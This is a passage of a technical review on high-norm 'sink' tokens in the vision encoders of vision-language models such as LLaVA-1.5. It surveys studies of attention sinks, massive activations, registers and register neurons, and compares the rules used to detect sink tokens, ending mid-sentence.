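# High-Norm Sink Tokens in the Vision Encoders of Vision-Language Models

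## How an image reaches the language model, and what a sink token is

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. In the open designs that researchers study most, a vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a projector converts those vectors into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. Each vector, called an image token, represents one small square of the image. In many vision encoders, a handful of image tokens have vectors far longer than the rest. They also receive much more than their share of attention, the operation through which tokens pass information to one another, so researchers call them sink tokens. Some studies find that these tokens hold a summary of the whole image, which helps the language model answer. Others find that they hold almost no information about the image and that deleting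 them does not make the answers worse.

### One image through LLaVA-1.5

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, the VLM used in much of this research. It makes a good worked example because its weights are open and its design is about as simple as a VLM gets, though it is three years old and well behind current models. The numbers below are for the 7-billion-parameter version, LLaVA-1.5-7B.

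The image starts as a square of 336 by 336 pixels. The vision encoder, a vision transformer (ViT) called CLIP, cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and turns each of the 576 patches into a vector. CLIP's developers trained it jointly with a text encoder so that an image and its caption end up with similar vectors. In that training, the vector for the whole image comes from an extra "class token" that is tied to no patch. LLaVA discards the class token and keeps the 576 patch vectors. The language model therefore never receives the one vector that CLIP was explicitly trained to make a global summary, which is partly why researchers care whether some patch token holds a summary of its own.

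CLIP has 24 layers, and LLaVA takes its vectors from the second-to-last. *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes the result as an array of 576 rows and 1,024 columns. The projector, a network of two fully connected layers, then maps each row from 1,024 numbers to the 4,096 that the language model uses. It processes each token separately, so it can't move information from one patch to another. If a token carries no information about the image when it enters the projector, it still carries none when it leaves.

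*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained the original LLaVA in two stages. The first stage trained only the projector, on image–caption pairs, and the second trained the projector and the language model together on questions and answers about images. The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout, as it did in LLaVA-1.5. Any odd tokens in the encoder's output therefore come from CLIP's own training, and the language model had to adapt to them.

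The 576 image tokens enter the language model as part of a longer sequence. According to *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the system tokens (a standing instruction to the model) come first, followed by the image tokens and then the text of the user's question. The language model, Vicuna-7B, processes this sequence and produces its answer one token at a time. It accounts for more than 95% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's parameters, according to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024).

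Other VLMs use a similar design but differ in image size and token count. InternVL3.5 takes an image of 448 by 448 pixels and merges each block of four neighbouring tokens into one, which leaves 256, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, encodes several views of one image separately and can pass on as many as 2,880 tokens in the set-up of *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). Because the views are encoded separately, each can have its own sinks.

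### Hidden states, norms and attention

Both the encoder and the language model are transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed. A transformer is a stack of layers. At every point in the stack each token has a current vector, its hidden state, and each layer updates that vector by adding to it. Neo and colleagues write the update for token *i* at layer *l* as

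$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where *a* comes from attention, which mixes in information from other tokens, and *f* comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token by itself. Because layers add and don't overwrite, a very large number that one layer writes into a hidden state stays there until a later layer cancels it.

The norm of a token is the length of its vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. In a long vector, one extreme entry can determine nearly all of the norm. A vector with 4,096 entries of 0.2 has norm 12.8. Changing one entry to 2,000 raises the norm to about 2,000, and the other 4,095 entries contribute almost nothing to it.

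Attention works through three further vectors that each layer computes from every hidden state. The query of a token encodes what the token is to be matched against, the key encodes what it offers for matching, and the value is what it passes on if the match succeeds. For a token *i*, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every available token *j*, and divides by the square root of the key's length *d*. This gives a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

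$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Each layer does this several times in parallel. Each copy, called an attention head, has its own learned queries, keys and values. *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026) reports that Vicuna-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. So "the attention a token receives" always means either an average over many heads or the attention from selected heads.

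The denominator in the formula is the sum of all the numerators, so the weights for any one query add up to one. No weight can be zero. A head therefore has no direct way to attend to nothing. A toy example has three tokens whose values are single numbers: 0.1 for the token that starts the text, 5 for a patch of sky and 8 for a patch with a dog.

| Case | Scores (start, sky, dog) | Weights (start, sky, dog) | Output |
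|---|---|---|---|
| The query matches the dog | 2, 0, 4 | 0.117, 0.016, 0.867 | 7.03 |
| The query matches nothing, and there is no sink | −4, −4, −4 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 4.37 |
| The query matches nothing, and the start token is a sink | 2, −4, −4 | 0.995, 0.0025, 0.0025 | 0.13 |

In the second row, every score is low, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the head spreads its attention evenly and writes a meaningless average of sky and dog into the hidden state. In the third row, the start token has a key that scores 2 with every query and a value close to zero. It receives most of the attention, so the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state. With this type of sink, a real match has to score above 2 to get most of the attention, as the dog does in the first row.

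The two transformers differ in which tokens can attend to which, and this affects where sinks can form. In the vision encoder, every token can attend to every other, so any patch is in principle equally well placed to become a sink. In the language model, a causal mask restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it, so only the first token is available to all the others. The mask also prevents image tokens from using information from the question, which comes after them. Their hidden states are therefore the same whatever the user asks, and the question can only change how much information the later text tokens take from them.

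### Sinks and massive activations in language models

The term "attention sink" comes from work on text. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted language models to run on endless text without storing all of it. The obvious approach, keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, fails badly. On a long book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the last 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens of the book plus the last 1,020. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

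Those four tokens matter because of their position at the start, not their content. When Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks, perplexity hardly changed, at 5.60. Their explanation, as in the toy example, is that softmax forces each head to put its surplus attention somewhere, and that the first tokens are convenient because all later tokens can attend to them. When those tokens drop out of memory, the softmax denominator loses a large part of its value, and the remaining weights shift far from anything that occurred in training.

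An attention sink is a token that receives far more than its share of attention, largely regardless of the input. The text sink is the text token, usually the first in the sequence, that takes most of a language model's surplus attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and similar models the first token often gets the highest attention in 98% of heads. This report uses "sink" to describe only the attention a token receives. The survey's definition also requires low information content, but researchers disagree about whether image sinks hold information. The question is also open for text sinks, as *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the first-token sink encodes structured, global information.

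Within months, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported that the hidden states of such tokens contain a few extremely large values, which it called massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in entries 1415 and 2533 of the vector, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. The largest is around 2,000, about 10,000 times the median. They appear abruptly at the second layer, stay nearly constant through the middle of the network and fade in the last few layers. The language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B descends from LLaMA2-7B, and Kang and colleagues found that some image tokens inside it develop massive activations in the same two entries.

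When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set each activation to its average over many texts, accuracy was 68.94%. Accuracy therefore depends on these activations being present but not on their varying with the text, so they act like a constant bias term stored in a token. The attention scores in the same model look much like those in the toy example. Many scores between ordinary tokens are negative, while scores are slightly positive wherever the key belongs to a token with massive activations.

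A later paper, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a huge entry leads to a sink because of normalisation. Models of the Llama family rescale each hidden state to a fixed length before computing queries, keys and values. In the vector above, this reduces the entry of 2,000 to 64 and the entries of 0.2 to 0.0064, whereas the entries of an ordinary token would come out around 1. Nearly all the differences between this token and others with the same spike become negligible. Its key and value are then almost the same for every input, which makes the key easy for queries to learn to match. The paper also shows that sinks can occur without massive activations. Changing the design suppressed massive activations but kept the sinks, and either could be removed without harming language modelling.

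The causes are still under study. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that one entry in the input to a particular feed-forward network triggers massive activations when it exceeds a threshold. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) links that model's first-token sink to three components, but each is missing from some other model that also has sinks. Different architectures must therefore produce sinks in different ways. This is a reason for caution about applying the account of text sinks to a vision encoder, which has no first token that everything else depends on.

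Sun, Chen and colleagues also looked briefly at vision encoders and found massive activations in the large version of CLIP. Again, the values were in fixed entries and acted as constants, but the patches where they appeared varied. The team took this as evidence against the earlier idea, introduced along with registers, that such tokens collect information about the whole image. Registers are extra tokens that take over the role of the high-norm patches.

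### The dispute over image tokens

Two papers published in 2026 extend that disagreement to VLMs. It concerns encoder sinks, which are image tokens that already have an outlying norm when they leave the vision encoder. Image tokens that look ordinary at that stage and become sinks only inside the language model are language-model sinks, which need separate treatment.

*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025, ICLR) concludes that encoder sinks carry high-level content about the image and help the language model answer some questions. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026, CVPR) concludes that encoder sinks are nearly identical from one image to the next and contribute almost nothing. Both teams studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement, but they used slightly different rules to identify the sinks.

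The sections below group the evidence by kind of study, because each kind answers a different question. A classifier may be able to read image content from a token even if the language model doesn't use that content. If deleting a token causes no loss, the token may have been empty, or other tokens may hold the same information. Deleting an image sink is also a milder change than the one Xiao and colleagues made to text, because the text sink at the start of the system prompt remains to absorb the surplus attention. Their result with line breaks shows that a token can be indispensable to a model even if it carries no content.

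## High-norm tokens in vision encoders studied on their own

Researchers came across encoder sinks while investigating a different problem in vision encoders that had no language model attached. DINOv2 is a family of encoders that Meta trained on images without captions or labels. It did well at estimating depth and dividing images into regions, but badly with LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patch vectors and that had worked well with the older DINO. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, looked for the reason in attention maps, which show how much attention the class token pays to each patch. DINO's maps followed the objects, but DINOv2's had isolated bright spots, mostly in the background.

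### Where and when the tokens appear

The bright spots were tokens with very large norms. In DINOv2-giant, which has 40 layers and 1.1 billion parameters, most patch tokens leave the encoder with a norm below 100. Another 2.37% of the tokens have norms above 150, roughly ten times the usual size. Darcet and colleagues chose the cutoff of 150 by hand from the gap between the two groups, and they warn that other models may need a different cutoff.

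The high-norm tokens separate from the other tokens around layer 15. They appear only after about a third of training. Of six DINOv2 models, from tiny to giant, only the three largest had them.

To find out what kind of patch becomes an encoder sink, the team compared each patch with its four neighbours at the start of the encoder, before attention had mixed them. Patches that later became sinks resembled their neighbours much more closely than other patches did. A typical one would be a piece of sky surrounded by more sky, so overwriting it loses very little information. Sinks are also more common near the edges of the image, where photographs tend to show background. In the released DINOv2 models, the sinks also fall into vertical stripes, which the team traced to the way the training code resized position information rather than to image content.

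### What linear probes read from them

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on a model's internal vectors to test what information they hold. Darcet and colleagues first probed for local information. One probe predicted a token's position in the image. It was exactly right for 41.7% of ordinary tokens and 22.8% of encoder sinks, with average errors of 0.79 and 5.09 grid steps. A second probe tried to reconstruct the pixels of the token's own patch, with an error of 18.38 for ordinary tokens and 25.23 for sinks.

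To test for global information, the team picked one token at random from each image, either a sink or an ordinary token, and trained a classifier to predict the image's category from that token's vector alone. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of their 14 datasets.

| Dataset | Class token | Encoder sink | Ordinary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 87.3 | 79.1 | 17.1 |
| Car models | 91.5 | 85.2 | 10.8 |
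| Bird species | 91.3 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Flower species | 99.7 | 99.6 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 broad categories) | 99.4 | 99.3 | 97.1 |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 86.0 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| Places205 (scenes) | 66.4 | 55.1 | 53.1 |

The aircraft result is the most striking because telling one airliner from another takes details of the aircraft, which a patch of empty sky doesn't contain. If a probe can identify the aircraft model from a background token, attention must have carried that information there from elsewhere in the image.

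The three-point gap on ImageNet looks oddly small by comparison. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on DINOv2-giant and got 68.3% for sinks and 50.0% for ordinary tokens. The training set-up differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the narrow gap is probably a quirk of the first experiment rather than a limit on the information the tokens hold.

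Darcet and colleagues proposed that a large, well-trained encoder learns to identify redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store and retrieve information about the whole image, discarding the patches' own content. The probes support the claim that these tokens contain information about the whole image, but they can't show that the encoder retrieves it.

### Registers

Registers were introduced on the reasoning that if the encoder needs working memory and uses background patches for it, giving it spare tokens should free those patches. A register is a learned vector, the same for every image, that enters the encoder alongside the patches, is processed with them in every layer, and is discarded at the end. The idea goes back to memory tokens in machine translation.

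Darcet and colleagues trained three encoders with and without registers: DINOv2-large, a base-size OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and a base-size DeiT-III, which learns from category labels. In all three, registers removed the outliers from the patch tokens. In DINOv2, the high norms and the global information moved to the registers. On the aircraft test, a probe scored 73.3% on the sinks of a model without registers and 71.1% on the single register of a model that had one. On ordinary patch tokens, it scored 15.5% without the register and 14.5% with it. One register was enough to clean up the attention maps, but the team chose four, which add less than 2% to the computation.

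How much this helps depends on the encoder. With DINOv2, the share of images in which LOST correctly found an object rose from 35.3% to 55.4% on one standard dataset, and segmentation improved by about a point. With OpenCLIP, the closest of the three to the encoders in VLMs, results barely changed, and LOST's success rate fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

The likely reason is that, for OpenCLIP, the team ran LOST on the value vectors, where the outliers don't show up, although they are obvious in the queries and keys. The team guesses that the matrix that computes the values maps the outlying part of the vector to roughly zero. A token with an outlying key and an ordinary value is similar to the sink in the toy example above.

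### A handful of neurons

Two years later, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, worked out how the norms get so large. They mainly studied OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the base-size model with 16-pixel patches. They measured the largest patch norm after each attention and feed-forward step, averaged over 1,000 images. The norm jumped after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and strong attention from the class token to single patches appeared only after that. In DINOv2-large, the same thing happened at layer 17.

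A feed-forward network expands a token's vector into a longer list of numbers, called neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the hidden state. Fewer than ten neurons in layer 6, which Jiang and colleagues called register neurons, had consistently large activations at the patch with the highest norm. Maps of where these neurons were active matched the positions of the outliers almost perfectly.

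The procedure for finding them needs no training:

1. Run the encoder on a set of images and, for each image, list the positions where the token's norm exceeds a threshold (75 for OpenCLIP, 150 for DINOv2-large).
2. For every neuron in the layers up to the point where outliers emerge, average its activation over those positions, and then over all the images.
3. Rank the neurons by this average and keep the top few. The team kept ten for OpenCLIP and 45 for DINOv2-large.

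To test whether the register neurons cause the outliers, the team copied each neuron's highest activation in the image to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm then appeared at the chosen patch, and the class token's attention moved there too. The team could also arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart. Randomly chosen neurons had no such effect, even when given the register neurons' activation values. The effect therefore depends on the vector that each register neuron adds. In OpenCLIP, these vectors have especially large values in a few shared entries, such as 408 and 579, which is why the massive activations appear in the same entries.

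Moving outliers also directly tests what happens to a patch that becomes one. Writing a misleading word on an object can make CLIP name the word instead of the object, which happened on 50.5% of a set of about 1,000 such images. Moving the outliers onto the patches with writing lowered the rate to 7.5%, and painting over the writing instead lowered it to 7.6%. Turning a patch into an outlier therefore hides its content about as well as erasing the pixels.

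Finally, the team moved the outliers out of the image by adding one extra token, initially all zeros, and sending the register activations there. This test-time register gives most of the benefit of a trained one. In DINOv2-large, it raised LOST's score from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for the version with trained registers. A probe for ImageNet categories scored 84.5% on the test-time register, the same as on the original outliers, and 73.3% on a patch in the centre of the image. The register also works in the encoder of a VLM, where it barely affects benchmark scores.

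### Does the encoder need the contents?

An appendix experiment by Jiang and colleagues is more relevant to the dispute about VLMs than those above. They set OpenCLIP's register neurons to zero without moving the activations elsewhere, so no outliers formed. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where the model picks the category whose written name best matches the image, fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave every attention head a constant key and value, computed by averaging the test-time register's keys and values over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%.

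A constant carries no information about the specific image, so for this task OpenCLIP needs the sinks to absorb surplus attention but doesn't need the information in them. Sun, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaMA2-7B when they replaced its massive activations with averages. OpenCLIP's sinks do contain information about the image, however. Baxevanakis and colleagues could identify the ImageNet category from a base-size OpenCLIP's sinks 69.5% of the time, compared with 59.2% for ordinary tokens.

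Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, examined where the class token gets its information in the last layer of DINOv2 models with registers. The class token attends mostly to patches in the small and base models, and more to registers in the large and giant models. High attention to registers doesn't show that they contribute much, because their value vectors might be tiny. Lappe and Giese therefore recomputed the class token twice, once letting it attend only to patches and once only to registers. They used centred kernel alignment to measure how well each version matched the full model in which images it placed close together. The patch-only version matched almost perfectly in the small and base models, but the register-only version matched better in the giant model. Registers that were the same for every image couldn't reproduce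 the way images differ from one another, so the giant model's registers must carry information about the image, and the class token must use it.

This evidence concerns registers, which take over the sinks' role but are different tokens. In the original giant model, which has no registers, Lappe and Giese found that the last layer changes the class token only a little. The class token mostly keeps what it accumulated in earlier layers, and patch tokens of any kind contribute only small corrections in that layer.

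They also explain how two teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same tokens. SINDER, a paper that proposes a method for repairing DINOv2, had argued that high-norm tokens are independent of the image because they're nearly identical from one image to the next. Lappe and Giese confirmed the observation for registers: the highest-norm register had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, where 1 means the same direction. But a few huge entries can produce that number by themselves. Suppose two vectors share one entry of 500, and their other 1,000 entries are unrelated values of plus or minus 0.5. Their cosine similarity is about 0.999. Before attention, the encoder's normalisation step scales the huge entries down, so whatever varies in the rest can still reach the keys and values. Near-identical vectors are therefore weak evidence that a token carries no information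 about the image.

### Why encoder sinks form

Register neurons account for the size of the norms, but not for why those neurons fire at a patch of sky or how information about an aircraft gets there. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, traced the process further back. Using 100 images and DINOv2-large, they picked out background patches that end up receiving more attention from the class token than any object patch does, and followed them through the layers. In blocks 13 to 15, these patches start to attend unusually strongly to the class token, which receives up to 40% of their total attention. Their norms rise sharply around block 17. The class token doesn't attend heavily to them until blocks 18 to 20.

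The order of events doesn't establish cause, so Ma and colleagues capped each patch's attention to the class token and spread the excess over the other tokens.

| Cap on attention to the class token | Average norm of the sink patches | Average norm of other background patches | Share of the class token's patch attention that goes to sink patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 54 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 | 24% |
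| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 16% |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 13% |

With no attention to the class token allowed, the norms fall by about three quarters. They are still more than twice those of other background patches, so this route explains most of the effect but not all of it. It also supplies the missing source of global information, since the class token is where the encoder gathers it. Ma and colleagues back this up with a simplified model, without feed-forward networks or normalisation. Let $\rho_\ell$ be the largest distance between any patch vector and the class token's vector at layer $\ell$, relative to the latter's length. If every patch pays at least a share $\varepsilon$ of its attention to the class token, then

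$$\rho_{\ell+1} \le \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho_\ell$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.4, three layers roughly halve the distance. The model doesn't explain why only some patches are affected or why their norms rise so sharply. A natural guess is that featureless patches activate the register neurons once they have absorbed enough of the class token, since the norms jump at the layer where Jiang and colleagues found those neurons active. Neither team tested this link.

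*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) argues that the root cause is the training objective. Most encoders learn from a signal about the whole image, such as a label or a caption, which does not reward keeping information in its proper place. Background patches are plentiful, so information about the object spreads into them. To measure this, the team checked whether the patch most similar to the class token lay on the object. It did in 42.7% of images for a standard ViT and 68.4% for a convolutional network. Adding registers removed the high norms, but the figure was still only 41.5%. DINO, which has no high-norm tokens, scored only 45.3%.

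The bias was also present from the start of training, long before high norms appear in DINOv2, so Shi and colleagues conclude that high norms are a late symptom of it. They measure similarity to the class token, which isn't the same as being a sink, but their results do show that removing high norms doesn't necessarily return information to the correct locations.

Changing the training objective can also change where the sink forms. *Let ViT Speak* (Fang, Lan et al., 2026) describes GenLIP, an encoder built as a single transformer that reads the image tokens and then predicts the caption word by word. Image tokens attend to one another freely, and text tokens attend only backwards. Attention concentrates on the first image token, much as it does on the first token in a language model. The paper argues that the model compresses the image into a token that all the text can attend to. That can't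 be the full explanation, because the text can attend to every other image token just as easily.

Their remedy is a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each head's output. The gate can shut off a head's output, so the head doesn't need a sink to add nothing. ImageNet accuracy from the frozen encoder was 76.2% without the gate and 83% to 84% with it. VLMs built on the encoder averaged 56.3 over 14 benchmarks with the gate, 55.1 with four registers and 53.3 with one register. The registers worked better when the team passed them to the language model than when it discarded them. The team expects less trouble in designs with a separate text decoder, where the sinks can form in the decoder.

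### Which encoders have them

Baxevanakis and colleagues checked the original claims on a wider range of encoders and found that an encoder's size poorly predicts how many high-norm tokens it has. The base-size OpenCLIP has at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. The table combines their survey with the results above.

| Encoder | Training signal | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | Images only | No high-norm tokens |
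| DINOv2, small and base | Images only | No high-norm tokens |
| DINOv2, large and giant | Images only | Clear outliers |
| OpenCLIP, base and larger | Images with captions | Clear outliers, even at base size |
| DeiT-III | Category labels | Outliers at base size and above; a long tail of high norms in the small model |
| Swin and PVT | Category labels | High-norm tokens with different contents |
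| GenLIP without its gate | Predicting captions | A sink at the first image token |

Swin and PVT are hierarchical encoders, which restrict attention or merge patches while processing the image. In one PVT model, a probe predicted the exact position of every high-norm token, but predicted the image's category less accurately from those tokens than from ordinary ones. The opposite holds in DINOv2, where high-norm tokens predict category better than ordinary tokens do and position less well.

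The finding that sinks lose local information also looks weaker outside DINOv2. In the base-size OpenCLIP, a probe identified the exact position of a sink 8.2% of the time and of an ordinary token 6.8% of the time. Its average error was larger for sinks (6.4 grid steps against 3.9), but even ordinary tokens in this encoder hold little information about position.

Baxevanakis and colleagues saw bright spots in DINOv2-large's attention maps with no matching high norms in its output, and concluded that high attention and high norm are separate things. The mismatch probably comes at least partly from where they measured. Jiang and colleagues found that norms in this model drop in the last layer, which is why both their team and Ma and colleagues measured one layer earlier.

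The choice of encoder also weakens a recent dissenting result. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, broke token vectors down into simpler features and found that the features of high-norm tokens mostly describe texture and background. Removing the five most active features changed the encoder's output by only 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for registers. But they used DINOv2-small, which has no separate group of outliers, and took the top 2.37% of its tokens by norm, so their high-norm tokens are probably just the ordinary tokens with the largest norms. The result for registers is also hard to interpret, because removing the five *least* active features changed the output almost as much (47.05%).

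The large CLIP model used in LLaVA-type VLMs is one of the encoders with clear outliers. Jiang and colleagues also found them there, and had to use 100 of the model's roughly 100,000 neurons to move them.

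## Rules for deciding which tokens are sinks

The two teams that disagree about encoder sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B used different rules to find them. Luo and colleagues counted every image token with a norm of at least 100 at CLIP's second-to-last layer, the layer whose output LLaVA uses. Fan and colleagues counted every token with a norm above 75 at the last layer. Other teams use the value of a single entry in the token's vector, or the attention the token receives inside the language model. These rules select only some of the same tokens, so findings about "visual sinks" in two papers may concern different tokens.

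Most of the rules share a form, which Luo and colleagues write as

$$\hat{I}^{\,l} = \{\, j : \phi(x_j^{\,l-1}) \ge \tau \,\}$$

Here $x_j^{l-1}$ is the hidden state of token *j* as it enters layer *l*, $\phi$ turns that vector into a single number, and $\tau$ is the threshold. A rule is therefore a choice of $\phi$, *l* and $\tau$.

### The norm in the encoder

The oldest rule, which Darcet and colleagues used for DINOv2-giant, uses the token's norm, so $\phi(x) = \|x\|$. The norm must be measured before the encoder's final normalisation step, because that step gives all tokens similar norms and would hide the outliers. Researchers have since used other thresholds for other encoders.

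| Encoder | VLM | Layer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-giant | None | Last | 150 |
| CLIP, large | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Last | 75 |
| CLIP, large | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Second-to-last | 100 |
| SigLIP | TinyLLaVA, two sizes | Second-to-last | 120 |
| InternViT | InternVL2.5-4B | Last | 35 |

SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from captioned images, and TinyLLaVA is a family of small VLMs built on the LLaVA design. The thresholds of 100, 120 and 35 are from Luo and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues chose the threshold of 75 for the base-size OpenCLIP, and Fan and colleagues reused it for a different model, the large CLIP. The tokens it selected there formed a single cluster of similar vectors, which suggests that few of them were ordinary tokens.

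InternVL's threshold is so low because its outliers are weaker. Luo and colleagues attribute this to InternVL passing on the output of the encoder's final layer, whereas the other VLMs they studied use the second-to-last. This fits the drop in norms that Jiang and colleagues saw in the last layer of DINOv2-large. The last layer may cancel the huge entries because no later encoder layer uses the token as a sink. However, InternVL also has its own encoder, InternViT, so the weaker outliers could come from the encoder, the choice of layer, or both. Comparing norms in the last two layers of InternViT would isolate the effect of the layer.

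The same effect makes it hard to compare the two thresholds for LLaVA. If CLIP's last layer also shrinks the outliers, the lower cutoff of 75 at that layer could select the same tokens as the cutoff of 100, or even fewer.

### One entry of the encoder's vector

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, used the fact that massive activations occur in fixed entries. They ran 300 images from GQA, a set of questions about photographs, through CLIP and looked for entries that were consistently far larger than all the others. They found one, entry 650. Their rule for an encoder sink, applied at the second-to-last layer, is

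$$|x[650]| \ge 60$$

A token that passes the entry-650 rule has a norm of at least 60, because no entry can be larger in magnitude than the vector's norm. That norm can still be below 100, and a token can have a norm above 100 without a spike at entry 650. The two rules will usually give the same result for extreme cases but may differ on the rest.

For SigLIP in the VLM LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the entry is 1076 and the threshold is 40. Some tokens leave the encoder with raised values in other entries, such as 192 and 833, but stay below 40 at entry 1076, so the single-entry rule counts them as ordinary at that stage. They later become sinks inside the language model, so Choi and colleagues class them as language-model sinks. A norm rule might have classed some of them as encoder sinks, so the line between the two kinds depends partly on the rule.

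### The sink-dimension value in the language model

To find image tokens that behave like text sinks, Kang and colleagues compute what they call the sink-dimension value:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \left| \frac{x[d]}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{m=1}^{D} x[m]^2}} \right|$$

The two entries are the sink dimensions of LLaMA-2, and *D* is the length of the vector, 4,096 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The denominator is the root mean square of the vector's entries, which measures their typical size. The value is therefore the ratio of the larger sink dimension to a typical entry. A token counts as a sink at a given layer if its value is 20 or more when it enters that layer.

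The highest possible value is the square root of 4,096, or 64, which a vector reaches when only one of its entries is nonzero. At the threshold of 20, the sink dimension accounts for 400/4,096, or about a tenth, of the squared norm, compared with about 1/4,096 for an ordinary entry. Because of the division, doubling every entry in a vector leaves its value unchanged, so a token can't pass merely by having a long vector.

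Kang and colleagues chose the threshold of 20 from a plot of sink-dimension values against attention. Among image tokens with high attention, the values formed two clearly separate groups, one low and one high. Some other tokens passed the threshold but received little attention. The team disregarded these because they contribute little to the model, but the rule still counts them as sinks because it detects an internal state that usually, but not always, accompanies high attention.

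Choi and colleagues also use a threshold of 20 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but they apply it to the raw value of entry 2533 without normalising it. The thresholds match only by coincidence. A token with a value of 30 at that entry and a root mean square of 2 would pass the raw rule but fail the normalised one, where its value is 15. In practice the difference may matter little for this model, because most image tokens have raw values below about 10 and the sinks are well above 20.

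For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, whose language model is Qwen2-7B, Choi and colleagues count a token as a sink if the raw value at entry 458 of its hidden state is at least 50. This works well at layer 5, where ordinary tokens stay below about 15. But hidden states grow as they pass through the model, and by layer 25 ordinary tokens reach about 45. Between layers 20 and 22, 50 to 100 tokens per image meet the threshold, compared with one to five in layers 4 to 18. Choi and colleagues treat this surge as an artefact of the fixed threshold. Dividing by the root mean square of the hidden state should cancel growth that affects all entries alike, so the normalised rule is probably safer in deep layers.

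Even the normalised rule needs a new threshold for each model. Luo and colleagues use 20 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 25 and 5 for the two TinyLLaVA models, and 4 for InternVL2.5-4B. They also apply the formula to different entries (982, 2494 and 3263 in LLaVA-1.5-7B), with a threshold of 4, to recognise encoder sinks that have entered the language model.

### Attention share

A more direct approach is to measure attention itself. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, average the attention that each image token receives from the question, over all heads and question tokens, and then divide by the total for the image:

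$$a_j = \frac{1}{H|Q|}\sum_{h}\sum_{i \in Q} \alpha_{ij}^{h}, \qquad r_j = \frac{a_j}{\sum_{m \in I} a_m}$$

With *n* image tokens, uniform attention would give each token a share of 1/*n*. A token is a sink if its share is at least 100 times that and it lies outside the box marking the object the question is about.

The box is necessary because high attention to the object in question isn't a fault. Of the tokens above the 100-fold mark in the upper half of the layers, 85% lay on that object in InternVL3-8B, compared with 5% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Without the box, the rule would mostly mislabel tokens on the object as sinks in InternVL3-8B. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the question with a generic prompt to see whether the sinks moved. The two sets of sinks overlapped by 73% to 92%, measured as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either.

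The threshold is stricter when the image has fewer tokens. With LLaVA's 576 tokens, 100 times the uniform share is 17.4% of all attention to the image, so at most five tokens can pass. With the roughly 3,300 tokens that Qwen3-VL used in this study, the threshold is about 3%.

### The direction of the key

A token can attract attention only through its key. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that if image sinks work like the text sink, their keys should point in the same direction as its key. They measure this with a centred cosine:

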